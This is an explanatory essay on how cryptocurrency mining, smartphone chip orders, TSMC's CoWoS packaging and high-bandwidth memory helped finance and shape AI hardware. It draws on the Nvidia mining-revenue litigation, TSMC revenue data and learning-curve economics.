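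The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. RBC assumed that Nvidia had 75% of the mining market, and the investors' complaint did not explain how RBC reached that share or the rest of its estimate. RBC also published its result five months before the investors filed their first full complaint, so Prysm's economists could have known RBC's figure when they made their own estimate.

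*Crypto-Mining's Impact on PC Sales* (Peddie, 2018) gave a much lower figure of 2.23 million cards from all manufacturers for mining in 2017, without explaining how they were counted. Using Prysm's figures for market share and price per card, Nvidia would have earned about $228 million from those cards. It had already reported $220 million from mining-only cards by October, which leaves at most about $8 million for GeForce cards. Yet an internal Nvidia study estimated that miners in China alone bought 800,000 GeForce cards between May and July, so Peddie's figure is almost certainly too low.

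The same internal study supports Huang's account for one month. In July 2017, Nvidia sold about 272,000 mining-only cards in China and an estimated 100,000 GeForce cards for mining, so mining-only cards met 73% of the demand. Sanchez thought this confirmed what Huang had told analysts. Fletcher replied that GeForce cards outsold mining-only cards worldwide by more than three to one in the next quarter. But that figure came from Prysm, so it could not settle whether Prysm was right.

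Nvidia estimated how much of its gaming revenue came from miners, but the federal court for the Northern District of California removed the numbers from the public version of its order. The investors' expert said Nvidia's estimates were substantially higher than the average estimate of the financial analysts cited by Nvidia's expert. The highest estimates among those analysts ranged from 12.6% of gaming revenue in the quarter ending in July 2017 to 25.3% in the quarter ending in January 2018. Prysm's figure for the quarter ending in October 2017 was $229 million, about 15% of gaming revenue.

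### Mining-only cards in 2021 and 2022

Nvidia tried again to separate miners from gamers during the third boom. It introduced another line of mining-only cards in early 2021 and limited new GeForce cards to roughly half their normal speed when mining ether. The mining-only cards brought in $550 million in fiscal 2022, but quarterly sales fell from $266 million in the middle of the year to $24 million at the end.

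The $550 million is a minimum, since miners continued to buy GeForce cards. Rella's 35% gives a rough upper limit. If miners had accounted for that share of Nvidia's $12.46 billion gaming revenue throughout fiscal 2022, they would have spent $4.4 billion in addition to what they spent on mining-only cards. The true figure must be well below that, because 35% was the highest share at any time and Nvidia's gaming revenue also included chips for laptops and consoles.

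### What the legal cases established

In May 2022 the SEC, the US financial regulator, found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors how much mining contributed to its gaming growth in two quarters of fiscal 2018 (SEC, 2022). Nvidia had information at the time that mining was driving the growth "in significant part". The company paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's announcement includes no estimate of how much miners spent.

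The appeals court ruled in August 2023 that the investors could pursue their claims against Nvidia and Huang. At that stage judges must accept a complaint's plausible allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that Prysm's $1.126 billion was correct. Fletcher relied on how similar Prysm's and RBC's results were, former employees' accounts of miners' orders, and the fall in Nvidia's sales when cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Sanchez objected that Prysm had seen no internal Nvidia data. He also thought the employees' accounts showed only that miners bought GeForce cards, which Nvidia had never denied.

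Fletcher also wrote that about half of Nvidia's gaming revenue between May and July 2017 came from miners. That must be a mistake, because his own figure for GeForce sales to miners, $199 million, was about a sixth of the quarter's gaming revenue.

Nvidia appealed to the Supreme Court, where most of the justices seemed unconvinced by its arguments, Fortune (2024) reported. The court dismissed the appeal that December without deciding the dispute.

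In March 2026 the federal court for the Northern District of California allowed the investors to sue as a group. The judge, Haywood Gilliam, had more evidence than the appeals court. He agreed with Nvidia that investors probably knew by May 2018 that miners were buying a lot of GeForce cards, and that most of the miners' demand in the quarter to April 2018 had gone to the mining-only card. But Nvidia failed to convince him that its statements had no effect on the share price. When the company reported disappointing results in November 2018, several analysts concluded that mining had contributed more to earlier sales than they had thought.

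The two sides signed a $290 million settlement on 24 November 2026, according to BLB&G's *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a case history from the investors' law firm. Nvidia denies wrongdoing, and its insurers will pay most of the money, according to The News International's *Nvidia agrees to pay $290 million to settle 2018 crypto investor lawsuit* (2026). If the court approves the deal, no trial will test Prysm's estimate against Nvidia's internal figures. The settlement amount doesn't indicate how much miners spent, because the case was about investors' losses on Nvidia shares.

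### The slump of 2018

Nvidia's sales of mining-only cards fell from $289 million in the quarter to April 2018 to $18 million in the next quarter. The company had expected meaningful sales to miners for the rest of the year, but in August it told investors to expect none. Its inventory of unsold products had grown from $797 million to $1.09 billion in one quarter. Some of that was for Turing, its next generation of GPUs.

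Distributors and shops also had too many mid-range gaming cards. Prices fell more slowly than Nvidia expected, and gamers waited to buy. In November Nvidia took a $57 million charge for older chips and components and planned to ship almost no old-generation mid-range cards for a quarter. The investors estimated the lost revenue at $600 million. Nvidia's shares fell 28.5% in two trading days.

The $57 million charge was about 3% of what Prysm estimates miners had spent. The $600 million matters more because it equals about a third of that spending. Some of the boom's revenue came from filling shops with cards that gamers would otherwise have bought later.

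### Mining money and Nvidia's chip plans

Prysm's estimates imply that miners spent $1.19 billion on Nvidia products in fiscal 2018 and $540 million in fiscal 2019. At Nvidia's average gross margin, those sales produced gross profits of about $710 million and $330 million, equal to 40% and 14% of its R&D spending in those years. These figures overstate how much mining added to Nvidia's gross profit, because the company was short of cards for part of the boom and could have sold some of the miners' cards to gamers.

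Nvidia increased its R&D spending by $580 million in fiscal 2019. Profits from sales to miners could have paid for the increase, but so could the growth in gross profit from data centres, which was about $640 million that year. Nvidia raised R&D spending by another $450 million in fiscal 2020, although it no longer expected any revenue from miners and gaming sales had fallen by 12%. After the third boom, R&D spending again rose while gaming revenue fell. In fiscal 2023, Nvidia spent $2.1 billion more on R&D, and its gaming revenue fell by $3.4 billion.

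If research budgets had depended on mining, Nvidia would probably have cut them in at least one of these slumps. Designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer, while demand from miners could disappear in three months. A company that expected such swings would be unlikely to begin a project that only mining could pay for. Nvidia announced the V100, its main AI chip of the period, in May 2017, so most of the design work came before the second boom.

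Miners still helped to pay for chips that Nvidia had already designed, because their purchases spread the design cost of the GeForce chips over more buyers. The special mining cards needed no new processor, so selling to miners added little cost. Miners almost certainly paid more than this incremental cost, which is Faulhaber's test.

Miners' money may have helped Nvidia in ways that its accounts don't show. Extra profit makes it easier to hire engineers early or to continue with a risky project, but no public document shows how Nvidia's managers used the money from miners. By fiscal 2022, its gross profit from data centres exceeded its whole R&D budget, so Nvidia could have paid for its AI chips without miners.

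### Did mining make GPUs faster?

Rella argues that games first created a market for fast parallel chips, and that demand from cryptocurrency miners then increased competition between chip designs and made GPUs faster still. He argues that this greater speed made neural networks practical, basing his case on close readings of computer-science papers.

Cryptocurrency mining probably did little to pay for the chips behind the early AI breakthroughs. Nvidia announced CUDA before Bitcoin existed, and the gaming cards that trained AlexNet went on sale in November 2010, when GPU mining had barely begun. Bitcoin miners at the time mostly chose AMD's cards, while deep-learning researchers used Nvidia's.

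Mining and AI later needed different improvements. The V100 and its successors got much of their speed at AI from 16-bit matrix units, which Ethereum's hash does not use.

Rella's argument is more plausible for memory. Ethereum miners would pay more for a card with faster memory, which also speeds up many neural networks. But gamers also wanted faster memory, and Nvidia's data-centre chips used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which its GeForce cards did not. In 2021 Nvidia also chose to slow ether mining on new GeForce cards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was designing them for miners.

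Miners indirectly influenced GPU speed by buying cards that added to Nvidia's and AMD's profits. Showing that this made later GPUs faster would require identifying a design that either company started, improved or brought forward because of mining. Rella's history of Ethereum mining contains no such case.

### Dearer cards

Until late 2016, average graphics-card prices were flat or falling slowly, according to Peddie. By February 2018, prices of mid-range and high-end cards had risen sharply, and some retailers were refusing to sell to known miners. In March, Huang said he was frustrated on behalf of "so many developers and gamers" who could not get new GeForce cards. In May, he told analysts that miners had driven up prices and that many gamers had been unable to buy the cards as a result.

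AI researchers who used gaming cards paid the same prices. A student with $2,800 could buy four high-end GeForce cards at about $700 each, but only two if the price doubled. With half the computing power, a one-week experiment would take about two weeks. Large AI companies were less affected because they bought data-centre cards such as the V100, which were far too expensive for most miners.

Peddie thought that most of the extra money buyers paid because of mining went to card brands and retailers, although the margins of the chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, also rose. If a shop charged an AI researcher $1,000 for a $700 card, the researcher paid $300 more, but little of that went toward Nvidia's development of better chips.

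Card prices in the third boom were probably even further above normal. An index of GPU prices fell by 40% between December 2021 and April 2022, according to Gordon, and a separate survey found an average fall of 15% in May. Together, these figures suggest that cards cost almost twice as much in December as at the end of May. The chief executive of Corsair, which makes computer parts, expected prices to fall below list price within about another month, so they were still slightly above it at that point.

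Graphics cards would probably have been scarce in 2021 even without Ethereum mining, since Sony and Nintendo also had trouble getting enough chips for their consoles, which miners did not buy. Card prices and the price of ether fell together in early 2022, which fits the view that mining had kept card prices up, but supplies were also improving.

### Used cards

When mining became unprofitable, AI researchers could buy miners' old cards cheaply. A used GeForce card can do the same arithmetic as a new one. The mining-only cards of 2017 lacked video functions, which neural networks don't need, but had the same processing power as gaming cards.

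Memory limited what buyers could do with these cards. A pair of GTX 1060s, with 3 or 6 GB each, had enough memory for AlexNet but too little for a large language model. Cards from the third boom were more useful. The most expensive, the RTX 3090, had 24 GB, so buyers could run fairly large language models at home.

The savings were probably small compared with Nvidia's spending on research and development. If 1% of the 11.7 million Nvidia cards in Prysm's estimate went to people who used them for AI, and each buyer saved $100, the total saving would be about $12 million, or 0.5% of that spending in fiscal 2019. A student who bought a card at the height of the boom for $300 above its list price would have overpaid by three times the amount each of those later buyers saved.

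## Factories, packaging and memory shared with other products

Cryptocurrency miners bought the same cards as AI researchers. Phone makers bought different chips, but TSMC made them in the same factories as AI chips, and phones still brought in almost half of its revenue in 2020. Unlike phone chips, AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining memory to a processor. HBM first went on sale in a gaming card, and the first CoWoS customer made programmable chips for communications equipment.

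### Filling a factory

A foundry pays for a new process node long before the node brings in much revenue. It spends years on research, builds and equips a factory, and then throws away many of the first chips because they don't work. It recovers these costs through the price of each wafer.

IBS estimated that a 2-nanometre factory would cost $28 billion. Suppose a foundry spreads that cost over five years, at $5.6 billion a year, and can process 600,000 wafers a year. A wafer holds 586 phone processors or about 60 of the largest AI chips.

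| Wafers sold per year | Factory cost per wafer | Per phone chip | Per large AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | $9,333 | $16 | $156 |
| 300,000 | $18,667 | $32 | $311 |
| 5,000 | $1.12 million | – | $18,667 |

The last row shows a factory that serves only AI buyers, at roughly the volume they bought in 2019. Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $2.98 billion in fiscal 2020 would equal sales of about 300,000 chips at nearly $10,000 each, which fit on 5,000 wafers. The factory alone would have cost almost twice as much per chip as buyers paid for the whole product. This exaggerates the problem, because factories cost less in 2019 and a foundry with so few orders would build a smaller one. But research on a new process costs the same whether the foundry makes 5,000 wafers or 600,000.

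Idle machines are expensive even for TSMC. In early 2019 its phone revenue fell by a third from the previous quarter, as it usually does after the autumn launches, and much of its 7 nm equipment sat unused. Lora Ho, the finance chief, told analysts that this lowered the gross margin by nearly 4 percentage points (Thomson Reuters, *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2019), or about $280 million on quarterly revenue of $7.1 billion.

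A wide range of customers reduces the risk. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and according to its annual report, this variety helps keep the factories busy and pay for future investment. But a new node starts with only a few customers. NOWnews (2019) reported that most of the 7 nm chips TSMC shipped in late 2018 were A12 processors for Apple's iPhone. When the new iPhones sold poorly, TSMC's results were at the low end of its forecast.

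New nodes are also less profitable at first. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026 because it was shipping more 2 nm chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). That cost the company about $600 million on revenue of $46.7 billion.

### Why phone chips came first

When a manufacturing process still has many defects, they spoil a greater share of large chips than of small ones. If defects land at random, the share of chips with none is e^(−*D*×*A*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip in square centimetres. A phone processor covers about 1 square centimetre, and Nvidia's GP100 covered 6.1. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of the phone chips would be perfect but only 5% of the GP100s. With 0.1 defects, the figures are 90% and 54%. Nvidia can sell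 a GPU with a few faulty units switched off, so the real difference is smaller, but a designer of very large chips still has good reason to let other companies use a process first.

The next table compares the dates on which Apple and Nvidia announced their first chips on three nodes.

| Node | Apple phone chip | Nvidia AI chip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | A12, September 2018 | A100, May 2020 | 20 months |
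| 5 nm | A14, September 2020 | H100, March 2022 | 18 months |
| 3 nm | A17 Pro, September 2023 | Rubin, 2026 | over two years |

Nvidia used TSMC's 4 nm processes for the H100 and Blackwell, and TSMC counts these processes as part of its 5 nm family. In October 2025 Blackwell and AMD's MI300 chips were still in that family, while Apple and MediaTek, which both design phone chips, were using 3 nm, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

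AMD has sometimes moved faster. It announced a data-centre card with a 7 nm GPU in November 2018, two months after the A12, although that GPU was just over half the size of the GP100. But its first 3 nm accelerators came 21 months after the A17 Pro.

By the end of 2019, before Nvidia announced the A100, TSMC had sold about NT$331 billion (nearly $11 billion) of 7 nm wafers, according to its 2019 annual report. The wafers went into AMD's computer processors and some mining chips as well as phones. Nvidia's gaming customers contributed little to revenue from this node, because Samsung made most of the GeForce chips of the A100's generation.

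Phone makers paid early for denser manufacturing processes because these let a phone do more on the same battery, and Apple needed a better chip every autumn. AI benefited as a side effect.

### From phones to data centres

In 2019 TSMC began to break down its revenue by "platform", and it gave 2018 figures for comparison. The table uses TSMC's annual reports for 2019 and 2020 and its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). The 2025 platform shares come from Manufacturing Dive and Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*, and the latest quarter's figures come from 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. The platform columns show shares of all revenue, and the node columns show shares of wafer revenue.

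| Period | Phones | High-performance computing | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm | 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 45% | 33% | 9% | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 49% | 30% | 27% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 48% | 33% | 33% | 8% | – | – |
| Q4 2024 | 35% | 53% | 14% | 34% | 26% | – |
| 2025 | 29% | 58% | 14% | 36% | 24% | – |
| Q3 2026 | 21% | 68% | 10% | 28% | 33% | 8% |

Phones were TSMC's largest source of revenue while it developed its 7 and 5 nm processes and during at least part of its work on 3 nm. High-performance computing overtook phones between 2020 and the end of 2024, by which time all three processes were in volume production.

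Besides AI chips, the category includes processors for PCs and tablets, networking chips and gaming GPUs, and in 2018 it also included mining chips. AI's share was small at first. Nvidia's data-centre products cost about $1.1 billion to make in fiscal 2020, assuming they earned the company's average gross margin. If all of that had gone to TSMC, it would have been about 3% of the foundry's 2019 revenue of roughly $35 billion, but much of it went on memory, circuit boards and assembly.

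AI now supplies most of TSMC's growth. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought the company about $32 billion, nearly as much as its total revenue for 2019. Phone revenue has grown too, from an average of $4.2 billion a quarter in 2019 to about $9.8 billion in that quarter.

### Learning from output

Production also teaches a foundry how to make chips more cheaply. Economists describe this with a learning curve, on which the unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total made so far, doubles. If *C*₁ is the cost at an output of one unit and *Q* is cumulative output, then

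*C* = *C*₁ × *Q*^(−*b*)

If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, *b* is −log₂(0.8), or about 0.32. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make once a foundry has made a million of them.

| Millions made so far | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the next chip | $100 | $80 | $64 | $51 | $41 | $33 | $26 |

If phone makers have already bought 64 million chips, the foundry can make a million for an AI company at about $26 each. If the AI company had ordered first, the cost would have fallen only to $100 each by the end of its million. Its order barely helps the phone makers, because going from 64 to 65 million chips lowers the cost by 0.5%.

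The example assumes that a foundry learns as much about AI chips from making phone chips as it would from making AI chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994) tested a similar question in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, using quarterly prices and shipments of DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They found that costs fell by an average of 20% each time cumulative output doubled, with main estimates ranging from 14% to 29% across chip generations.

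They also asked how much firms learned from each other. In their model, a firm's experience is its own output plus a fraction of everyone else's, and they estimated that fraction at about 0.3. A firm learned roughly three times as much from making one of its own chips as from a competitor making one, regardless of the competitor's country. But a firm's competitors together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so it still learned more from their combined output than from its own.

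Suppose the AI company in the example goes to a different foundry, which has made one million chips while its competitor has made 64 million for phones. The experience of the AI company's foundry counts as 1 + 0.3 × 64, or 20.2 million chips, and its cost is about $38. AI buyers would get most of the benefit of the phone makers' orders even without sharing a factory with them.

Irwin and Klenow found that experience making one generation of memory chips meaningfully lowered the cost of the next in only two of the seven cases they tested. If logic chips behave the same way, phone orders at 7 nm made the A100 cheaper but did little to lower the cost of the H100, which was made at 5 nm. The H100 benefited because phone makers were also the first to use 5 nm.

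The 20% figure is uncertain. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model of how firms compete. When they allowed costs to change with time as well as with output, their estimate of the learning rate fell to 1.3% for one generation and rose to 31.5% for another. Memory makers also produce one design in huge numbers, while TSMC makes thousands of different designs. Some of what TSMC learns applies to the whole process, but some applies only to one chip's design.

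High production volume alone may not lower chipmakers' costs. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that chipmakers cut costs through deliberate work on defects, rather than as a by-product of making more chips. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang, TSMC's former head of research, said his engineers worked night shifts so that test wafers would come back sooner. On this view, phone makers' orders mattered partly because they helped pay the engineers who did this work.

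Lower costs don't guarantee lower prices. TSMC's target gross margin was about 50% in 2019, and its actual margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Phone orders gave AI chip designers a working manufacturing process earlier than they could have paid for one, but TSMC kept a good part of the savings.

### The packaging that Nvidia turned down

Chiang retired in 2006, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, called him back in 2009. Chiang wanted to work on packaging, which TSMC had always left to other companies because it needed little technology and earned little money.

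Chiang was thinking of graphics chips. An Nvidia GPU at the time exchanged data with eight memory chips, but the wires on a circuit board were so wide that the memory had to sit some distance away. In a simulation by Chiang's staff, this distance led to losses of about 30% in speed and 60% in power. Wires on silicon can run a thousand times closer together, so Chiang proposed replacing that part of the board with a slab of silicon called an interposer and putting the GPU and memory side by side on top of it. The interposer did not need the latest manufacturing process, so TSMC could make it with one that was three generations old.

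Chiang asked for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment, and Chang agreed at once. The team had the technology working about a year later. TSMC named it CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate".

Nvidia liked TSMC's packaging technology but did not buy it. According to Chiang, an Nvidia executive complained that TSMC wanted a 30% margin when packaging companies accepted 5%, and that TSMC would not hold stock for Nvidia as those companies did. Chiang came to see that any customer would also be taking a big risk with an untested technology.

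The only early customer was Xilinx, which made programmable chips, whose circuits buyers configure after purchase. Xilinx used CoWoS to join four pieces of silicon into one very large chip that it could sell for a high price. It ordered 50 wafers a month, and Chiang says he "became a joke in the company". TSMC says one of the chips, the Virtex-7 2000T, went into volume production in early 2013. TSMC recommended that chip for testing other companies' chip designs before manufacture.

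Qualcomm, the phone-chip designer that was then TSMC's biggest customer, wasn't interested in CoWoS because of its price. A Qualcomm vice-president eventually told Chiang over dinner that he would pay one cent per square millimetre, but CoWoS cost seven cents.

For a phone processor of 100 square millimetres, that meant $7 instead of $1, on a chip that costs $40 or less to make. TSMC developed a simpler and slower method, InFO, that met the one-cent target, and Chiang credits it with winning Apple's business from Samsung. Makers of AI and scientific chips could afford the higher price. The interposer in Nvidia's P100 measured 1,200 square millimetres, according to WikiChip. At seven cents per square millimetre, it would have cost $84, a small fraction of the price of a data-centre card.

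Nvidia announced the P100 in April 2016, about five years after TSMC had CoWoS working. Several of the next CoWoS customers made chips for scientific computing. A TSMC timeline lists Nvidia's GV100 and a processor from the Japanese company NEC in 2017, then Fujitsu's A64FX in 2018. NEC and Fujitsu designed theirs for supercomputers. By April 2019, TSMC was telling investors that AI and high-performance computing, including scientific computing, were increasing demand for CoWoS.

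Chiang had designed CoWoS for GPUs, so its use in AI chips was not an accidental borrowing from an unrelated industry. But the $100 million came from TSMC's general profits when Qualcomm was its biggest customer, so phone-chip designers helped pay for the technology, though they then refused to buy it. The first orders came from Xilinx.

### Memory for a gaming card

AMD was working on the same problem from the memory side. Ordinary graphics memory gets its speed by sending data very fast over a fairly small number of wires, which uses a lot of power. HBM uses far more wires and runs each of them more slowly. A stack in the first generation had four memory chips on top of a control chip, with 1,024 data wires that each carried a billion bits a second:

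1,024 × 1 billion ÷ 8 = 128 billion bytes per second

A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so HBM also needs something like an interposer.

AMD and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix proposed a standard for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2010, according to SemiWiki, and announced their joint work in 2011. Smith (2015) recalled in *AMD Dives Deep On High Bandwidth Memory* that they pitched HBM as the successor to graphics memory. SK Hynix made the first HBM chip in 2013, and the industry adopted the standard that October.

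High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was designed for more than games. *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard* (O'Connor, 2014) described it as memory for future GPUs and scientific computers, and listed the error correction that scientists wanted among its aims.

Gamers were the first people who could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix began volume shipments in June 2015 for AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X graphics card, according to CDRinfo's *SK Hynix Ramps Production of High Bandwidth Memory*. The Taiwanese foundry UMC made the card's interposer, and the packaging companies Amkor and ASE worked on the assembly. Because AMD did not use TSMC's CoWoS packaging, the card's buyers helped pay for HBM but not for TSMC's packaging.

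HBM did not catch on in gaming. Each stack held only 1 GB, so the Fury X had 4 GB, only 1 GB more than the cards used to train AlexNet three years earlier. Ordinary graphics memory kept improving and was much cheaper, and AMD went back to it for its new gaming chips in mid-2019.

Data centres took over as the main market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung started making the second generation, HBM2, in January 2016. Three months later Nvidia announced the P100, a data-centre chip with 16 GB of HBM2 in four stacks. By 2019 SK hynix was describing memory for machine learning as a specialised market with premium prices, in contrast to the "broad & cheap" market for ordinary memory. Each stack in AMD's MI300X, launched at the end of 2023, holds 24 GB, compared with 1 GB in a first-generation stack.

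No public accounts show what HBM cost to develop. SK Hynix and AMD seem to have paid most of that cost, using money from sales of ordinary memory, PC processors and graphics cards. SK Hynix also built the first stacks with an existing memory process, so buyers of PCs, phones and servers had already paid for much of the technology inside HBM. Their contribution is therefore larger and harder to measure than that of the few gamers who bought a Fury X.

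### Paying for expansion

Inventing HBM and CoWoS cost much less than making them in today's quantities. Xilinx's 50 wafers a month would have yielded fewer than 3,000 interposers the size of the P100's. At that rate, TSMC would need 125 years to package 4.5 million Blackwell chips, the low end of Epoch AI's modeled range, even if their interposers were no larger than the P100's.

Epoch AI's cost estimates for the B200 imply that 4.5 million chips require about $5 billion of packaging and $13 billion of HBM. Packaging revenue from one generation of Nvidia's AI chips is therefore about 50 times what Chiang requested for equipment, though his figure excludes the salaries of the 400 engineers.

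By the same estimate, the processor silicon accounts for only 14% of what a B200 costs to make, which limits how much phone orders can have saved AI buyers on each chip. If that silicon cost twice as much without those orders, the whole chip would cost $7,300 to make instead of $6,400.

AI buyers have also paid for most of the improvements to CoWoS since about 2020. In March 2020, TSMC announced a 1,700-square-millimetre interposer developed with Broadcom, which designs networking and custom AI chips (TSMC, 2020). The interposer was twice the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that the company now makes packages five times that limit and is developing versions of nine and fourteen times (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

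In 2019 TSMC planned to invest between $10 billion and $11 billion, with about a tenth of it for advanced packaging and mask-making. TSMC said it planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and later raised that to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Phone makers will use some of the new capacity.

AI buyers are now paying to expand a 3 nm process that phone makers were the first to use. TSMC began volume production with it in 2022. Because demand remains so strong, the company plans to open another 3 nm factory in southern Taiwan in the first half of 2028.

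## What Bitcoin mining passed on: custom chips and sites with power

Bitcoin miners switched from GPUs to custom chips (ASICs) around 2013, many of them made by TSMC. These chips had little in common with AI accelerators, and the companies that designed them had little success selling AI chips. Miners' sites have been more useful to AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Core Scientific, which built its sites for mining, earned more than $200 million by renting out space and power for AI computers.

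### Why miners left GPUs

A Bitcoin miner runs a hash function called SHA-256 twice for each guess. The function mixes its input in 64 rounds of additions, rotations (moving the bits of a number along in a circle) and simple logical steps. A GPU needs thousands of operations per guess. An ASIC designer can build a separate circuit for every round and send guesses through them as if on an assembly line, so one finished guess comes out at every clock tick. The rotations need no calculating circuits, because the designer can just connect the wires in a different order.

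Taylor (2017) dated the first Bitcoin ASIC to January 2013. One early model, sold on a USB stick, used a 130 nm process, about a decade older than the 28 nm process behind AMD's Radeon HD 7970, a $450 gaming card. The stick made 330 million guesses a second, half as many as the card, but used only 2.5 watts. It was 40 times as energy-efficient as the card and cost less than a quarter as much for the same speed.

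Later chips widened the gap. Bitmain, a Chinese company that came to dominate the business, sold a machine called the Antminer S9 for $2,100. Its 189 chips, made on a 16 nm process, together produced 13.5 trillion guesses a second. Each chip cost $11, including its share of the machine, and was about 100 times as fast as the $450 gaming card.

The Bitcoin network makes the puzzle harder as miners add computing power, so new machines reduce what existing ones earn. Once a GPU earned less than its electricity cost, its owner had to switch it off. Taylor calculated that a typical machine earned more than half of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. Miners therefore wanted the newest chips as early as possible, and their suppliers moved from 130 nm to 16 nm chips in about two and a half years.

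The first of these chips cost very little to develop compared with the $500 million that industry experts told Reuters a custom AI chip costs. ASICMiner, which made the USB stick, raised about $160,000 from investors on an internet forum. Butterfly Labs took more than $250,000 in advance orders on the first day, which helped pay for masks that cost about $500,000. Its chip used four to eight times as much power as planned, and some customers waited about a year for their machines.

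### A mining chip and an AI chip compared

The table compares early mining hardware with Google's first TPU. The TPU's details come from *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018).

| | Bitcoin chip | Google's first TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Task | one fixed calculation | matrix arithmetic for many different networks |
| Size | 16 to 56 mm² (2013) | about 300 mm² |
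| Memory on the chip | almost none | a 24 MB buffer, filling a third of the chip |
| Memory beside the chip | none | 8 GB |
| Link to the host computer | very slow is enough | 12.5 GB per second |
| Power | about 7 W (Antminer S9) | 40 W |
| Software | a small control program | a compiler and two layers of drivers |

A mining chip needs only a short summary of the next batch of payments. It can then test billions of guesses before it has a result to send, without exchanging data with other mining chips. A neural-network chip has to store or fetch millions of weights, and chips that share a large network have to exchange results constantly. Google gave its second-generation TPU 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and its third-generation TPU 32 GB.

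These differences also make a Bitcoin chip cheaper to design. Connecting a 16 nm chip to ordinary memory required about $875,000 in circuit licenses, according to Xie and colleagues, and a standard high-speed link to the host computer cost another $900,000. A Bitcoin chip needs neither, so its designers needed only a library of basic circuits, which cost about $100,000, although they paid the same $5.7 million for masks as anyone else.

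Miners' engineers therefore had little practice with the hardest parts of an AI accelerator to get right: the memory system, the links and the compiler. But they became very good at running chips at low voltage and removing heat from hundreds of them in a small box. BitFury, one of Bitmain's competitors, wired its chips in series, like Christmas lights, which removed the need for voltage converters that made up 20% to 40% of a mining server's cost. This works well when every chip draws the same current all the time, but it would be much harder with AI accelerators, whose power use varies with the workload.

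ASICs also had a far smaller advantage over GPUs in AI than in mining. Xie and colleagues estimated that a 28 nm Bitcoin ASIC was about 1,000 times cheaper than a GPU for the same amount of work, counting hardware, electricity and other running expenses. For neural networks, they estimated that their own chip, which existed only as a design, was about 200 times cheaper than Nvidia's Tesla K20X, a card from 2012. But Google's second TPU, a real product, only roughly halved the cost of training an image-recognition network compared with renting Nvidia's V100, which had its own matrix circuits. GPUs disappeared from Bitcoin mining within a few years, but they still outsell most ASICs in AI.

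Mining may have taught the chip industry more about the economics of custom chips than about circuit design. Xie and colleagues proposed as a rule of thumb that a custom chip is likely to save money if running the calculation on existing hardware costs twice as much per year as developing the chip, and the chip at least halves that running cost. A company that spends $20 million a year on a calculation could then recover a $10 million development cost in one year. The group wrote that, in its work on mining, it had predicted the TPU before Google announced the chip in 2016. Google was already using TPUs in 2015, however, and had built them because it expected its speech and image services to need far more computing.

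### Mining orders at TSMC

Bitmain published its accounts in September 2018, when it applied to sell shares in Hong Kong. Its revenue had risen about tenfold in a year, to $2.8 billion in the first half of 2018, and 94.3% of that came from mining hardware, according to the Taipei Times (2018). The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put Bitmain's share of the mining-hardware market at nearly 75%. In 2017 Bitmain's revenue was about $2.5 billion, while Nvidia's data-centre business took in $1.93 billion in almost the same twelve months. Miners were therefore spending more with one maker of Bitcoin chips than AI developers and scientists together were spending on Nvidia's data-centre products. Nvidia's total revenue of $9.7 billion was still almost four times Bitmain's, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018).

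TSMC supplied nearly 60% of Bitmain's chips in 2017 and early 2018, according to CoinDesk's *Chip Maker TSMC Reports 'Big Drop' in Crypto Mining Revenue* (2019). In TSMC's *Q4 2017 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018), an analyst recalled that mining had brought the foundry $350 million to $400 million in the third quarter of 2017, which was 4% to 5% of its revenue. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, declined to give newer figures.

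The same analyst asked whether TSMC would expand to meet miners' demand. Chang replied that because this demand was volatile, "we are not going to add the capacity specifically for crypto". Three months later, C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2018 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018) that the company would expand only for lasting demand. His co-chief executive, Mark Liu, said TSMC was serving miners with its available capacity.

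This isn't the whole story. TSMC was expanding for high-performance computing in general, which included mining. It also started production at its new 16 nm factory in Nanjing a few months early because demand for that process was high. That demand came from miners as well as makers of phone chips, GPUs and AI chips. But TSMC had broken ground in Nanjing in July 2016, before the boom, and much of the equipment came from its factories in Taiwan. At most, miners helped bring forward some 16 nm production by a few months, on a process in use since 2015.

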